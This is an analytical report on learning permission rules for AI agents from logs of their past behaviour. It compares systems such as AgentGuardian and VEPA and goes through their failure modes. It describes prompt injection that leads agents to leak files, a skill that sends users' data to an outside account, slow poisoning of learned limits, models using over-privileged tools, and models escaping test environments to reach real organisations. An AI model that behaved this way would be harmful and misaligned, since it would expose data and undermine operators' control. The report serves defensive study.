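The score rises as the observation period lengthens to 30 days, then falls slightly. With longer periods, the algorithm generally permitted more of the actions people later took, but also more that they did not take. The scores for 30 and 60 days differ by only 0.0006, which is too little to justify preferring 30 days in other settings. Results were also more erratic for the 7-day and 15-day periods, which Sanders and Yue attribute to a lack of data.

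In the same study, Sanders and Yue compared their algorithm, which generalises from the log, with a baseline that grants only the permissions people used during the observation period. On the same data, their algorithm had an AUC of 0.9973, against 0.9269 for the baseline. With 30 days of logs, it permitted more of the later activity than the baseline did with 120 days. Part of the advantage comes from its ability to use details such as a request's location in its rules, while the baseline used only users, operations and resources.

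### How a high score can hide rare actions

An AUC of 0.9993 hides failures on rare actions, because the true positive rate counts every event separately. An action that people perform 1,000 times has 1,000 times as much influence on that rate as one they perform once. The AUC also does not mean that the policy handled 99.93% of actions correctly.

Suppose the finance agent makes 10,000 calls of 20 kinds in the later period, and only one is a month-end export. A policy that blocks the export and permits everything else has a true positive rate of 99.99%. If we count kinds of action instead of calls, it permits 19 out of 20, or 95%. Neither figure reflects how important the export is, but the failure is easier to see in the second.

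Rhapsody, by contrast, gives a request the same weight whether it occurs once or 1,000 times. Cotrini Jimenez made this choice because his datasets didn't record how often each request occurred, and he acknowledges that frequencies could be useful.

The company's usage figures suggest that many of the different actions users performed were rare. The average active user performed about 66 different actions in the first month and 63 in the last, but 168 over the full 16 months. These figures are not directly comparable because the set of active users changed, but a single month probably contained well under half of the different actions a typical user eventually performed. Mined policies could still score highly, because they generalised beyond the log and frequent actions made up most of the count.

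The false positive rate has a different problem because it counts permission to delete a database the same as permission to view a list. An unused permission has no frequency, so Sanders and Yue count each possible combination of user, action, resource and circumstances once. Most of their experiments had 510 million combinations, so a false positive rate of 0.05, at the low end of one set of results, would leave about 25 million unused combinations permitted. Many of these are near-duplicates, such as the same action from a different state.

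The results also cover only 38 users, all of them human. Sanders and Yue removed events from automated accounts because these behaved so consistently that good policies could be derived almost directly from their logs. An AI agent does not closely match either group. It is an automated account, but a language model chooses its steps, so its behaviour may be much less regular than a script's.

### Results for 11 Amazon roles

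D'Antoni et al. tested IAM-PolicyRefiner on 11 roles from four Amazon accounts that colleagues had volunteered. A role is an identity with its own permissions that people or programs can take on for a task. Each role's logs covered three months of 2023 and contained about 65,000 to 322,000 requests.

When the tool used the full logs, it removed 76% of the permitted actions on average. The smallest reduction was 43%, for a role cut from seven actions to four, and the largest was 99%, for one cut from 235 to two. These figures measure how much unused permission the original policies contained, but not whether anyone would need the removed actions later.

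To test how well the refined policies would hold, the researchers gave the tool only the first part of each log and checked the result against later requests. With the first 5% of requests, or four to five days of activity if requests arrived at a steady rate, the policies for six of the 11 roles permitted everything in the log. With 10%, the policy for one of the other roles permitted only 62%. With 50%, or about six weeks, the policies for all 11 roles permitted everything.

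In the paper's text, the 62% is a share of all requests, but in the graph's label it is a share of the requests left out of the refinement. The difference matters because the tool always permits the requests it learned from. If the 62% includes that first 10%, the policy permitted 52 of the remaining 90 percentage points, or about 58% of the requests it had not seen. The role had 92,521 requests in all, so the policy would have blocked about 35,000 of them if the 62% includes the first 10%, and about 32,000 if it doesn't.

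Some roles needed more than 5% of the log because their type of work changed. Their early requests created resources or wrote data, and later requests deleted those resources or moved the data elsewhere. A policy based on the early requests permitted creation but not deletion. A longer observation window would have helped only if it lasted until the later type of work began, regardless of how many requests it added.

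An operator therefore can't choose a window from the number of requests alone. Five percent of the log was enough for six roles, but a policy based on 10% of another role's log blocked more than a third of that role's requests. That first 10% might not have revealed the problem, but someone who knew that the resources were temporary could have predicted the deletions and added the permission by hand.

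The perfect result at 50% covers only the second half of a three-month log, so it provides little evidence about quarterly or annual tasks, or about the unusual actions people take during an emergency. D'Antoni and colleagues claim good results only for logs that span more than two months. The logs came from development accounts, where people build and test software. Work in these accounts may change more often than in a live service, which would make the test harder, but it may also leave out failures and customer requests that occur only in live use. The study included no production accounts, so it can't show which effect is larger.

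## How are rules learned from an AI agent's behaviour, and how good are they?

Policy mining suits cloud accounts partly because cloud log entries have a regular form: a user, an operation and a resource. An AI agent's log also has regular parts, such as tool names, but whether a call is safe often depends on text that a language model wrote for that call alone. A few research systems now learn rules from such logs. AgentGuardian is the closest to the use of shadow mode described earlier, because it monitors an agent for a fixed period and then generates the rules.

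### Why an agent is harder to learn from than a program

A list of permitted tools is easy to learn but often too coarse. *ToolFence* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' tool calls, gives the example of a tool that sends money. If a rule only permits the tool, the agent can pay anyone. A useful rule also has to restrict the recipient, and learning that restriction from a log requires deciding which new recipients are similar enough to the old ones to be allowed. Free text is even harder, because if the finance agent writes a different note to each customer, a rule that permits only the recorded notes blocks every new one.

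The order of calls also varies between runs of the same task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) contrasts this with conventional software, where the code fixes which function calls which.

An agent's log also contains the model's own mistakes. Even when nobody is attacking it, the agent may request a file that does not exist or call a tool unrelated to the task. If the operators later replace the model, the new one may do the same work with different calls, while the rules still describe the old model's behaviour. A newly added tool has no logged calls from which to learn rules.

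### How AgentGuardian turns traces into rules

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) calls its observation window the staging phase. Users give the agent valid tasks while a logging tool records the prompts and the model's reasoning and outputs, including tool calls. The method assumes that nobody misleads the agent during this phase. Before the software generates rules, reviewers can remove odd inputs, or the software can drop inputs below a minimum frequency, though that would also drop rare legitimate inputs.

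The software first builds a graph of the orders in which the agent may call its tools. Each node is a tool, and an arrow runs from one tool to another if the second came directly after the first in at least one trace. In the published example, a research agent lists the files in a directory, reads one or more of them, and then searches the internet one or more times. The graph has no arrow from listing files to searching, so the software treats a search directly after listing files as a violation.

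How much such a graph permits depends on whether it stores neighbouring pairs of calls or whole paths. Suppose the finance agent's log contains these two sequences:

- read a complaint, look up the customer, email the customer
- read the confidential accounts, look up the customer, write an internal note

A graph of neighbouring pairs would also allow the agent to read the confidential accounts, look up the customer and then email the customer, because each step directly follows the previous one somewhere in the log. A graph of whole paths would block that sequence. Abaev and colleagues define their graph by pairs, but their published example also lists the complete path that must come before each tool.

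Rules based on whole paths are safer, but it takes more traces to cover every valid path. If the finance agent looks up an invoice, a customer, a delivery and a payment in any order before it issues a refund, there are 24 possible orders but only 12 ordered pairs of neighbouring lookups. Each trace adds at most one of the 24 orders, or three of the 12 pairs. Repeated calls are restricted less tightly. The published graph marks file reading as repeatable with no maximum, so an agent that read three files per task during staging could later read 300.

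An agent can email a report to an attacker at the same point where it normally emails one to its user, so the software learns restrictions on inputs as well as on the order of calls. It converts each recorded call into a list of 150 numbers. The tool's input takes up 64 of them, the model's reasoning 32, the result 32 and the type of tool 16. The last six cover features including the amount of text, the time of day and the duration. The software then groups calls with similar numbers into clusters. Abaev and colleagues give the example of a travel agent whose inputs "New York", "Washington" and "Chicago" start in separate clusters, which then merge into one for American cities.

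Each cluster yields one rule. For text, the software looks for shared beginnings and endings and writes a regular expression, which is a pattern describing a set of strings, such as all email addresses at one company. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then merges the draft patterns into a smaller set that should still cover every legitimate input. For numbers, the rule takes the lowest and highest values in the cluster. The complete check on a call is:

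call allowed = (the graph contains the path to this tool) and (rule 1 accepts the call, or rule 2 accepts it, or …)

Under enforcement, the software checks each tool call this way. If a call fails the check, the software raises an alert and reports the failure to the model that directs the agent. In critical cases, the software may end the run.

### Limits taken from the highest and lowest values

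The published rule for the research agent's file-reading tool allows at most 9,318 tokens of input (a token is a unit of text, often part of a word) and permits reading only between 07:33 and 20:25. The software took these times from the calls it had recorded, although the caption describes them as normal working hours. If the users had started their staging tasks at ten, the rule would have blocked file reads before ten.

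An operator can work out in advance how often a limit set this way will wrongly block legitimate calls. Suppose the log contains 60 calls to a tool, and the next legitimate call comes from the same distribution. Each of the 61 calls is equally likely to have the largest value, so the new call has a 1/61 (1.6%) chance of exceeding the old maximum. The published rule has six limits of this kind: input length, output length, earliest time, latest time, idle time and processing time. Together they would block up to 6/61 of legitimate calls, or about 10%. In a cluster of only ten calls, each limit alone would block one legitimate call in 11.

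In their test, Abaev and colleagues loosened these limits by counting an attribute as a violation only if it was more than twice the learned value. They allowed no margin for the time of day. The researchers chose the factor of two themselves rather than having the software learn it from the traces.

### The file-path rule

The same published rule restricts which files the agent may read. According to the caption, the agent may read only text files in the folders "Cars" and "AI", and in "AI" only those whose names start with "ai" and end with "-2025". The printed pattern is:

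`\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt`

The vertical bars separate three alternatives, and a path needs to match only one. The third is just `[^\s]*`, which matches any run of characters without a space, so the pattern accepts any path that starts with "./", contains no spaces and ends in ".txt".

The pattern accepts the path `./HR/salaries.txt`. The path doesn't start with "./Cars/" or "./AI/ai-", so the first two alternatives fail, but the third matches "HR/salaries" and the ending ".txt" follows.

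| Path | Limit described in the caption | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ./Cars/prices.txt | Allow | Allow |
| ./AI/ai-chips-2025.txt | Allow | Allow |
| ./AI/notes.txt | Deny | Allow |
| ./HR/salaries.txt | Deny | Allow |
| ./../payroll/march.txt | Deny | Allow |
| ./HR/salaries.pdf | Deny | Deny |

If the software used the pattern as printed, the folder limit had no effect. The two stricter alternatives are redundant because the third matches everything they match. Deleting the third would restore most of the limit, but the path `./Cars/../HR/salaries.txt` would still match the first alternative, even though ".." means "go up one folder" and the file is therefore outside "Cars". The software would have to resolve such paths before checking them.

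The third alternative may be there to cover folders other than "Cars" and "AI". One of the published benign samples asks for a summary of files in a folder called "Cardiology", which a rule limited to those two would have blocked. The merging step must keep every legitimate input covered, and a pattern that accepts nearly anything easily does that. A person reading the rule could instead have added "Cardiology" to the list of folders.

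### What the test results can settle

Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two multi-agent applications. The Knowledge Assistant researches a topic, summarises files and emails the result. IT Support diagnoses computer problems and can run commands. For each application, they generated 100 benign inputs, using 60 for staging and 40 for the test. They also added ten misleading inputs for each, containing wrong values or instructions meant to divert the agent.

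The software accepted two of the 20 misleading inputs, both in IT Support, and rejected eight of the 80 benign ones, five in the Knowledge Assistant and three in IT Support. Both rates are 10%, but the first is less certain because it comes from 20 inputs rather than 80. An exact 95% interval (the Clopper–Pearson method) gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. For two acceptances in 20, the upper end is 32%, because at a true rate of 32% the chance of seeing two or fewer would be only 2.5%.

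| Result | Count | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading inputs accepted, Knowledge Assistant | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| Misleading inputs accepted, IT Support | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2.5% to 56% |
| Misleading inputs accepted, both | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1.2% to 32% |
| Benign inputs rejected, both | 8 of 80 | 10% | 4.4% to 19% |

The learned rules might therefore miss as few as one misleading input in 80 or as many as nearly one in three. Even with a perfect score on 20 cases, the true miss rate could still have been 17%.

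These intervals cover only chance variation, on the assumption that the misleading inputs are a random sample of what the agent would face. The two published examples for the Knowledge Assistant look much easier to catch than such a sample would be. One has an email address with two @ signs and the other has one with none, so a simple check of the address format would catch both. One also names the folder "C:\Program Files", which fails the file pattern because it does not start with "./". An attacker who wanted the salaries file would use a valid address and a path that matches the pattern.

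The misleading inputs for IT Support are more realistic. In one, the user complains of a slow system and then asks the agent to list every user on the company's network. The harmful instruction is embedded in ordinary text, and Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that patterns cannot reliably separate benign from hostile instructions in free text. They add that filtering for phrases such as "forget previous instructions" is not enough against current attacks.

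Four of the eight wrongful denials came from inputs up to five times the expected length or processing that took up to ten times the expected time. The other four came from call sequences that the graph did not contain. None came from the text patterns, as one would expect if many of them were as loose as the one for file paths.

A further six benign tasks failed because the model, GPT-4.1, hallucinated. In the Knowledge Assistant it made up the names of files to summarise, and in IT Support it proposed irrelevant tools. The software flagged all six as violations. Abaev and colleagues count these separately, which is reasonable, since an agent does not need a file that doesn't exist. But the user still doesn't get the summary, and if these six are included, 14 of the 80 legitimate tasks (17.5%) ran into a violation. A text pattern can't be used to check whether a file exists, so it will catch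 an invented name only if the name has an unusual form.

These failures rose from 4 to 24 in the Knowledge Assistant and from 2 to 13 in IT Support with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini. Abaev and colleagues report that smaller models' errors also appeared in the staging traces and led to worse rules. An operator who changes the model would therefore have good reason to repeat the staging phase, even if the tools and tasks stay the same.

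The test was also favourable because the researchers produced the staging inputs and the benign test inputs in the same way, by varying the same parameters. It therefore resembles the random splits used in older policy-mining studies more than it does a later period of live work. It contains no new kinds of task, so the wrongful denial rate of 10% is probably lower than an operator would see after several months.

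### Why more examples made the patterns tighter

In the cloud studies, policies mined from longer logs generally permitted more, because the logs contained more kinds of activity. Abaev and colleagues found the reverse when they compared the patterns in rules generated from 10, 30 and 60 inputs. For a tool that writes files, the pattern learned from 10 inputs accepted any text, while the patterns learned from 60 were much more specific.

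This is surprising, because finding shared beginnings and endings cannot produce it alone. Consider two paths:

- ./AI/ai-chips-2025.txt
- ./AI/ai-law-2025.txt

The paths share the beginning "./AI/ai-". Adding ./Cars/prices.txt shortens the shared beginning to "./", and no further path can lengthen it, so more examples within a single group can only loosen this kind of pattern. If the patterns became tighter, it was probably because the software sorted the larger set into more and purer clusters, or because the language model guessed the structure better when it had more drafts to merge. Abaev and colleagues, who call the result "tightening the belt" and illustrate it with one tool, do not distinguish between these explanations.

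The researchers had planned to test the rules learned from fewer inputs on the remaining inputs, but dropped the test because patterns learned from ten inputs matched everything. As a result, there are no error rates for the smaller samples and no basis for predicting whether 120 inputs would produce better rules than 60.

In shadow mode, a pattern that accepts any text would flag no actions, giving the same misleading zero as the mistyped $20,000 refund limit. An operator can find the error by reading the pattern or by testing it with a file path from a forbidden folder.

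### Letting a model propose rules and software decide

A language model is good at guessing the general rule behind a few cases, but it may guess a different one each time. VEPA, a system from researchers at Google and the University of North Carolina (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), uses a model only to propose rules and leaves the decision to ordinary software. It starts with no rules and learns from feedback. After each batch of events, it receives the correct answer, allow or refuse, for some of them.

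In VEPA, a small language model converts each event into a record before any rule applies. The record has eight parts, including the action, the data, the recipient and the authorisation, and the model fills them from a fixed vocabulary, so the rules don't have to match patterns in free text. Each rule is a list of conditions with a decision, such as "if the data is confidential and the recipient is external, refuse".

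An update then goes through these steps:

1. A larger model sees the events that the current policy got wrong and proposes changes. It can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
2. Software rejects the proposal if a rule uses a term outside the vocabulary, or if two rules with opposite decisions could apply to the same event. A rule that allows refunds to existing customers conflicts with one that refuses refunds abroad, because a customer may be both. The software returns such a conflict to the model as an example to avoid.
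3. Software replays the stored events through each surviving candidate and scores it twice, once on repairing past errors and once on preserving decisions that were already correct.
4. After up to 30 proposals, the software picks the candidate whose lower score is highest. A candidate with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 beats one with 0.9 and 0.6.
5. A rule in the chosen policy takes effect only when enough labelled events support it.

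Until a rule passes the last step, it is effectively in shadow mode, and the software counts the events on which the rule would have been right or wrong. VEPA starts with all error rates equally likely and updates its estimate of the rule's error rate with each labelled event. The rule becomes active when the median of the estimate is 5% or lower. This takes 13 supporting events with no errors, about 32 with one error, and about 51 with two.

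Thirteen events are not many, since with a median of 5% there is still a nearly one-half chance that the true error rate is above 5%. A rule with no observed errors would need 58 supporting events to bring that chance down to 5% under the same assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that rules could take effect quickly when labels are scarce. Operators can set a stricter value, for instance for rules that allow actions rather than refuse them.

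The researchers tested VEPA on 3,293 recorded cases from three benchmarks of agent safety and security. They gave it the cases in batches, usually ten, and revealed the correct answers for half of each batch only after VEPA had decided. This test follows the order of events more closely than AgentGuardian's does, but the researchers shuffled the cases, so their order doesn't reflect natural change over time.

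By the end, VEPA's active rules covered about 80% to 89% of new events, depending on the benchmark. On the events its rules covered, VEPA had an F1 score of 0.81 on one benchmark and 0.76 on another, 0.02 and 0.09 higher than the best alternative. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and is averaged here over the decisions to allow and to refuse. On a mixture of all three benchmarks, VEPA scored 0.86, compared with 0.80 for LiSA, a system that keeps its lessons as written notes for a language model to interpret.

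The checks contributed most of this gain. The score on the mixture fell by 0.13 when the researchers accepted the model's proposals without them, but by only 0.03 when they dropped the evidence requirement. VEPA also made 3.8% of previously correct decisions wrong, compared with 8.5% for LiSA.

The scores do not fit well with a 5% limit on errors. If wrong permissions and wrong refusals are about equally common, an F1 of 0.81 means that roughly 19% of decisions were wrong, yet every active rule had an estimated error rate of 5% or less. Nguyen and colleagues give what is probably part of the explanation. The events that support a new rule may be the same ones that led the model to propose it, so the rule fits them better than it will fit new events. They suggest counting only evidence the model has not seen, or only events that arrive after the rule is created, which would make rules slower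 to take effect.

VEPA needs labels, which an operator would have to get from reviewers, but it does not need many. With labels for only 5% of events, its score on the mixture was still 0.79. Its fixed vocabulary is a greater limitation, because its conditions can only test whether a value belongs to a set of named categories. It could not learn a $200 refund limit unless someone had already defined refunds above $200 as a category. It also has no rules about sequences of calls. The software's decisions depend on the accuracy of a record that a language model writes and an attacker may be able to influence.

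### How common learned rules are

Few agents run on rules learned this way. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins up to April 2026. They found a way to specify a policy in 13 of the papers, 14 of the products and eight of the plugins. Of these 35, they classify only AgentGuardian as learning its rules from observed behaviour. In the products, people write the rules as settings, code or plain-language instructions.

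The survey may undercount such systems, because it leaves out defences that involve no human and relies on public documents for products. Its classification is also open to dispute in at least one case. Wang and colleagues describe Agent-Sentry as checking actions against the user's request, but *Agent-Sentry* (2026) aims to block any action that does not fit known legitimate executions. The system records whether each argument came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one. Suppose the finance agent normally takes the account number for a refund from the company's customer database. If it takes the number from an incoming email instead, the call looks the same in an ordinary log, but Agent-Sentry records the different origin. Rules about origin avoid much of the difficulty with free text, because they do not have to describe what a legitimate account number looks like.

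*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a system that learns from its audit log which tools an agent needs for each of six types of task. A small neural network chooses which of 17 tools the agent can see. In training, it earns 1 point for a completed task, loses up to 0.3 for offering more tools than necessary, and loses 5 for each call that a separate safety component blocks. The network therefore learns to avoid only the harms that the safety component already detects. It also produces no rules that a reviewer could read, so a fault like the one in the file-path pattern would be much harder to find.

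Most research on generating agent policies uses sources other than logs. In their survey from November 2026, Zhou and Zhang list policy documents, task descriptions and users' preferences as sources of rules, but not records of past behaviour. Rules from these sources also have gaps. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports a test in which the software planned each task in advance and permitted only the tools in the plan. This blocked 16.2% of benign tasks, almost always because the plan had left out a tool the agent needed. AgentGuardian's 10% comes from different tasks, so the two figures can't show which method is better. The errors also have different causes. A plan omits tools that nobody foresaw, and a log of earlier runs would include some of them.

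## What goes wrong when observed behaviour is treated as permitted?

A log of earlier runs will include tools that a planner forgot, but it may also include calls that the agent should never have made. Software that turns every logged call into a permission will allow both. Xu and Stoller's point that a log gives a lower bound on what people are entitled to do holds only if an existing policy kept everyone within their entitlements at the time. If an agent's only policy is in shadow mode, nothing keeps the agent within its entitlements, so its log can contain calls outside them as well as omit some calls it is entitled to make.

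### Possible, authorised and necessary

A successful call proves only that the agent was able to make it, not that anyone had authorised it or that the task required it. Zhou and Zhang point out that completing a task does not show that the agent stayed within the authority the user gave it. Suppose a customer asks the finance agent about one invoice, and the agent downloads the whole customer list, finds the invoice and answers correctly. The log would show a completed task and no errors.

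Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, turn both questions into a test for agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. The test covers sensitive actions, such as reading private data, sending data out or running commands. For an action a and a user's request p:

OverPriv(a, p) = not Auth(a, p), or Unnec(a, p)

Auth(a, p) is true if the user's request authorises the action, including the data it uses and where that data goes. Unnec(a, p) is true if the skill can run again without the action, keep the core steps of the task and still meet the user's goal. A list of past calls is not enough to determine either, because checking Auth requires knowing what the user asked for and checking Unnec requires another run.

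One skill that Wu and colleagues examined, "deep-work", keeps a local record of a person's work sessions and charts it. When a user asks for the last seven days, the skill also tells the agent to send the report, along with details of the computer and its command history, to an outside Telegram account. An agent that followed these instructions would do this each time the user asked for that report, so the leak would be one of the most regular entries in the log.

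Wu and colleagues' software flagged 6,590 of 68,312 published skills (9.6%) as over-privileged, but the true share may be lower. On a labelled set of 100 over-privileged and 100 benign skills, the software had an F1 score of 94.53%, which corresponds to 95 correct detections and six false alarms. At those rates, about 4% of the published skills would be over-privileged, though six false alarms are too few to make that estimate reliable.

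Testing one action at a time also has a limit, because an action can be necessary to the agent's plan without being necessary to the task. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report. One processes approved records locally, while the other retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. Removing any permission from the second plan may break it, yet the first plan needs none of the extra access. A log of successful runs therefore shows a set of permissions that was enough for the task, but a much smaller set might also have been enough.

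### Powerful tools used for ordinary work

Agents often choose more powerful tools than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and business. Each scenario had one task and six tools, three with narrow privileges and three with broad ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task alone, so no task required a broad one.

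Yang and colleagues made calls to the narrow tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to privilege, such as a lost connection. The model had up to five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if the model used a broad tool before it had tried all the narrow ones.

Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rates were 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in five scenarios, after one narrow tool failed in 13, and after two failed in 35.

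These rates do not predict how often agents overreach in live use, where tools fail less often than in the simulation. Some of the choices counted as overreach are also defensible, since a person who had seen two tools fail might not bother with a third. But reasonable and careless choices have the same effect on a learned policy, because both add the broad tool to the log.

Suppose the finance agent normally uses a tool that looks up one invoice, but can also run any query on the accounts database. During the two-week observation period, the lookup tool goes down for an afternoon, and the agent makes 30 database queries instead. A policy learned from that period would still permit unrestricted queries after the lookup tool is working again. A reviewer who sees 30 successful queries would have to know about the outage to realise that the agent does not normally need them.

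Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues tested one such method on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's score on a benchmark of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling models to prefer the least powerful tool helped, though less so after failures. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. A policy learned from the log of an agent with that rate would still include many unnecessary permissions.

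### Misuse and mistakes during the window

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Abaev and colleagues give the example of a file called "project_summary.pdf" that hides an instruction to find and leak confidential documents. If the agent follows such an instruction during AgentGuardian's staging phase, the software learns the sequence of calls that leaked the documents as a valid path.

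Abaev and colleagues assume "that no misleading activity occurs during this period." Their experiment follows the same assumption, so its results do not show how well the rules would work if staging had included an attack.

IAM-PolicyRefiner also depends on the log containing no malicious requests. It keeps every logged request permitted, so it cannot remove a permission that an attacker used during the observation period.

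The agent's own mistakes get into the rules in a similar way. Failed calls are easy to filter out, but mistaken calls that succeed are harder to find. If the finance agent confuses two customers with the same surname and opens the wrong one's records, the log contains an ordinary successful read. Software that learns only from successful calls would still learn from that read.

### Why a frequency threshold cannot identify theft

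AgentGuardian can apply a minimum frequency to its staging log. This works well if mistakes are scattered and legitimate work is repetitive. For example, it would drop a tool call the agent made once by mistake and keep the thousands of invoice reads.

This fails for the finance agent's month-end export. Suppose the 14-day window includes the end of a month, so the agent exports the accounts to the company's accountant once. In the same window, a hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice makes the agent export the accounts to a thief, also once. A second thief sends three such invoices and receives the accounts each time.

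| Logged action | Count | Legitimate? | Minimum of 1 | Minimum of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | 6,000 | Yes | Permit | Permit |
| Export to the accountant | 1 | Yes | Permit | Block |
| Export to the first thief | 1 | No | Permit | Block |
| Export to the second thief | 3 | No | Permit | Permit |

No minimum can permit the accountant and block the first thief, because the rule depends only on the count and their counts are equal. With a minimum of two or three, the policy blocks the accountant and permits the second thief. A longer window does not solve this, because over a year the accountant and a thief who stole the accounts every month would each receive 12 exports.

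The result also depends on how the software groups calls. If it counts exports by tool name alone, all five fall into one group, which meets a minimum of two, so the policy permits exports to any destination. If it counts each destination separately, the count doesn't distinguish a legitimate destination that appears only once from a thief's. A learned policy has to group similar inputs to generalise, but this grouping can hide a rare theft among frequent legitimate calls.

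The finance team can tell the exports apart using facts that aren't in the log. The accountant is on its list of approved recipients, and the books close at the end of the month. Zhou and Zhang make a related distinction between evidence and authority. A trusted directory can supply the address of a recipient whom the user has already approved, but a document that the agent happens to read doesn't give it authority to use a new one. A system that records where each argument came from, as Agent-Sentry does, could apply this distinction, but a count of observed actions can't.

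### Slow poisoning

If a policy permits every logged call, an attacker needs to succeed only once during the observation period. If reviewers look for sudden changes, or the software allows only small departures from past behaviour, an attacker can instead shift the baseline gradually. Researchers first studied this problem in network security, where some intrusion detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag deviations from it. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues warned in *Antidote* (2009) that this method invites attackers to manipulate the training data so that the detector misses later attacks.

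The detector they studied uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main patterns in traffic across a network. In experiments by the same group, such a detector missed 4% of attacks when its training data was clean and 24% when the attacker had increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%. A more patient attacker, who increased the traffic by about 5% a week, had a 50% chance of evading the detector after three weeks.

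An agent's policy is open to gradual poisoning if the operators keep updating it from new logs, as AgentGuardian allows. Suppose the finance agent's software sets its refund limit at the highest refund seen, which is $145, but accepts refunds of up to twice the limit so that it does not block normal variation. An attacker who obtains a $290 refund before the next monthly update raises the limit to $290, which makes a $580 refund acceptable the following month. After k updates the limit is:

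limit = $145 × 2^k

After six months, it is $9,280. The rule in force at the time allowed every one of these refunds, so the record contains no would-be denials that could have alerted the finance team.

Poisoning works when the attacker faces no constraints, but suitable constraints on the learning process can make it very difficult. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits on how far an attacker can shift a detector that treats the average of past data as normal and flags anything too far from it.

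A simplified version shows why. If the average covers n past calls and the detector accepts any call within a distance r of it, one call at the edge moves the average by r/(n + 1). Each accepted call increases n, so the next one moves the average by less. Starting from 10,000 calls, an attacker would need about 17,000 more to move the average by r and about 191,000 to move it by 3r, even if no legitimate calls arrived to pull it back. Software that discards old calls to keep up with changes in the work would lose much of this protection.

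More simply, the finance team can set a fixed ceiling that learning can't raise. If the maximum refund is $200, the monthly updates can adjust the limit below that, but no attacker can push it above $200. IAM-PolicyRefiner uses the original policy as this kind of ceiling.

### Exposure while the rules are in shadow

If the agent sends the accounts to a thief on the third day of the window, a well-written rule in shadow mode correctly records a would-be denial, but the thief still gets the accounts. A longer window gives the operators more evidence and the attacker more time. If each session has a probability q of containing an attack that succeeds, the chance of at least one in n sessions is:

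1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is one in 1,000, the chance of harm during the window is 39% over the finance agent's 500 sessions. Doubling the window to 28 days raises it to 63%. A policy learned from the log has the same chance of containing an attack.

Operators can reduce the harm by enforcing a few rules from the start, ideally those against effects that nobody can undo, and leaving the rest in shadow mode. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking an agent's access does not recall information already delivered, and that a compensating action such as a refund cannot reverse a disclosure. The finance team might enforce a list of approved export recipients immediately while it tests the refund limit in shadow mode. The team would then learn less about what the agent does with exports, because the rule would block any export to an unlisted address.

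Operators can reduce the exposure further by using a staging environment with test accounts and trusted users, which also makes a clean log more likely. The protection depends on the environment being as isolated as the operators believe.

### Recorded but unnoticed at Anthropic

Anthropic discovered in July 2026 that some of its test environments were not isolated. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The exercises produced a detailed record that nobody had examined for this problem, although they were not a shadow-mode period and nobody was deriving rules from them.

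The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, and found all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the activity either. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and its evaluation partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

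The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. If reviewers had read a random 1% of the runs, they would have had only a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. A frequency threshold would probably have kept such rare behaviour out of a learned policy, but it would also have discarded the evidence of the breaches without alerting anyone. Operators who use a threshold should send the discarded calls to a reviewer.

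Even a targeted search can miss cases if it starts from a wrong belief about where to look. In September, Anthropic reported that its first review had left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. One of these transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the search found no further cases.

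It is still unclear whether anyone was assigned to read the network logs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether Anthropic or its partner had seen unusual activity before 23 July, whether they had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. According to the letter, Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter did not address the question about unusual activity. Before an observation window starts, an operator could name a reviewer and decide which events require an immediate response.

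### The case for learning from observation

Hand-written rules have problems too. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that strict ones cut the success rate of attacks to nearly zero in earlier work, but argue that people can't list every valid input. For example, someone writing a policy for an AI travel agent would have to list every destination and landmark.

Software can also grant an agent more access than a correctly written policy permits. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that allows the agent to send any email. If the mail service checks only the credential, it will accept a message to anyone. A log could reveal this mistake if the agent ever wrote to someone else.

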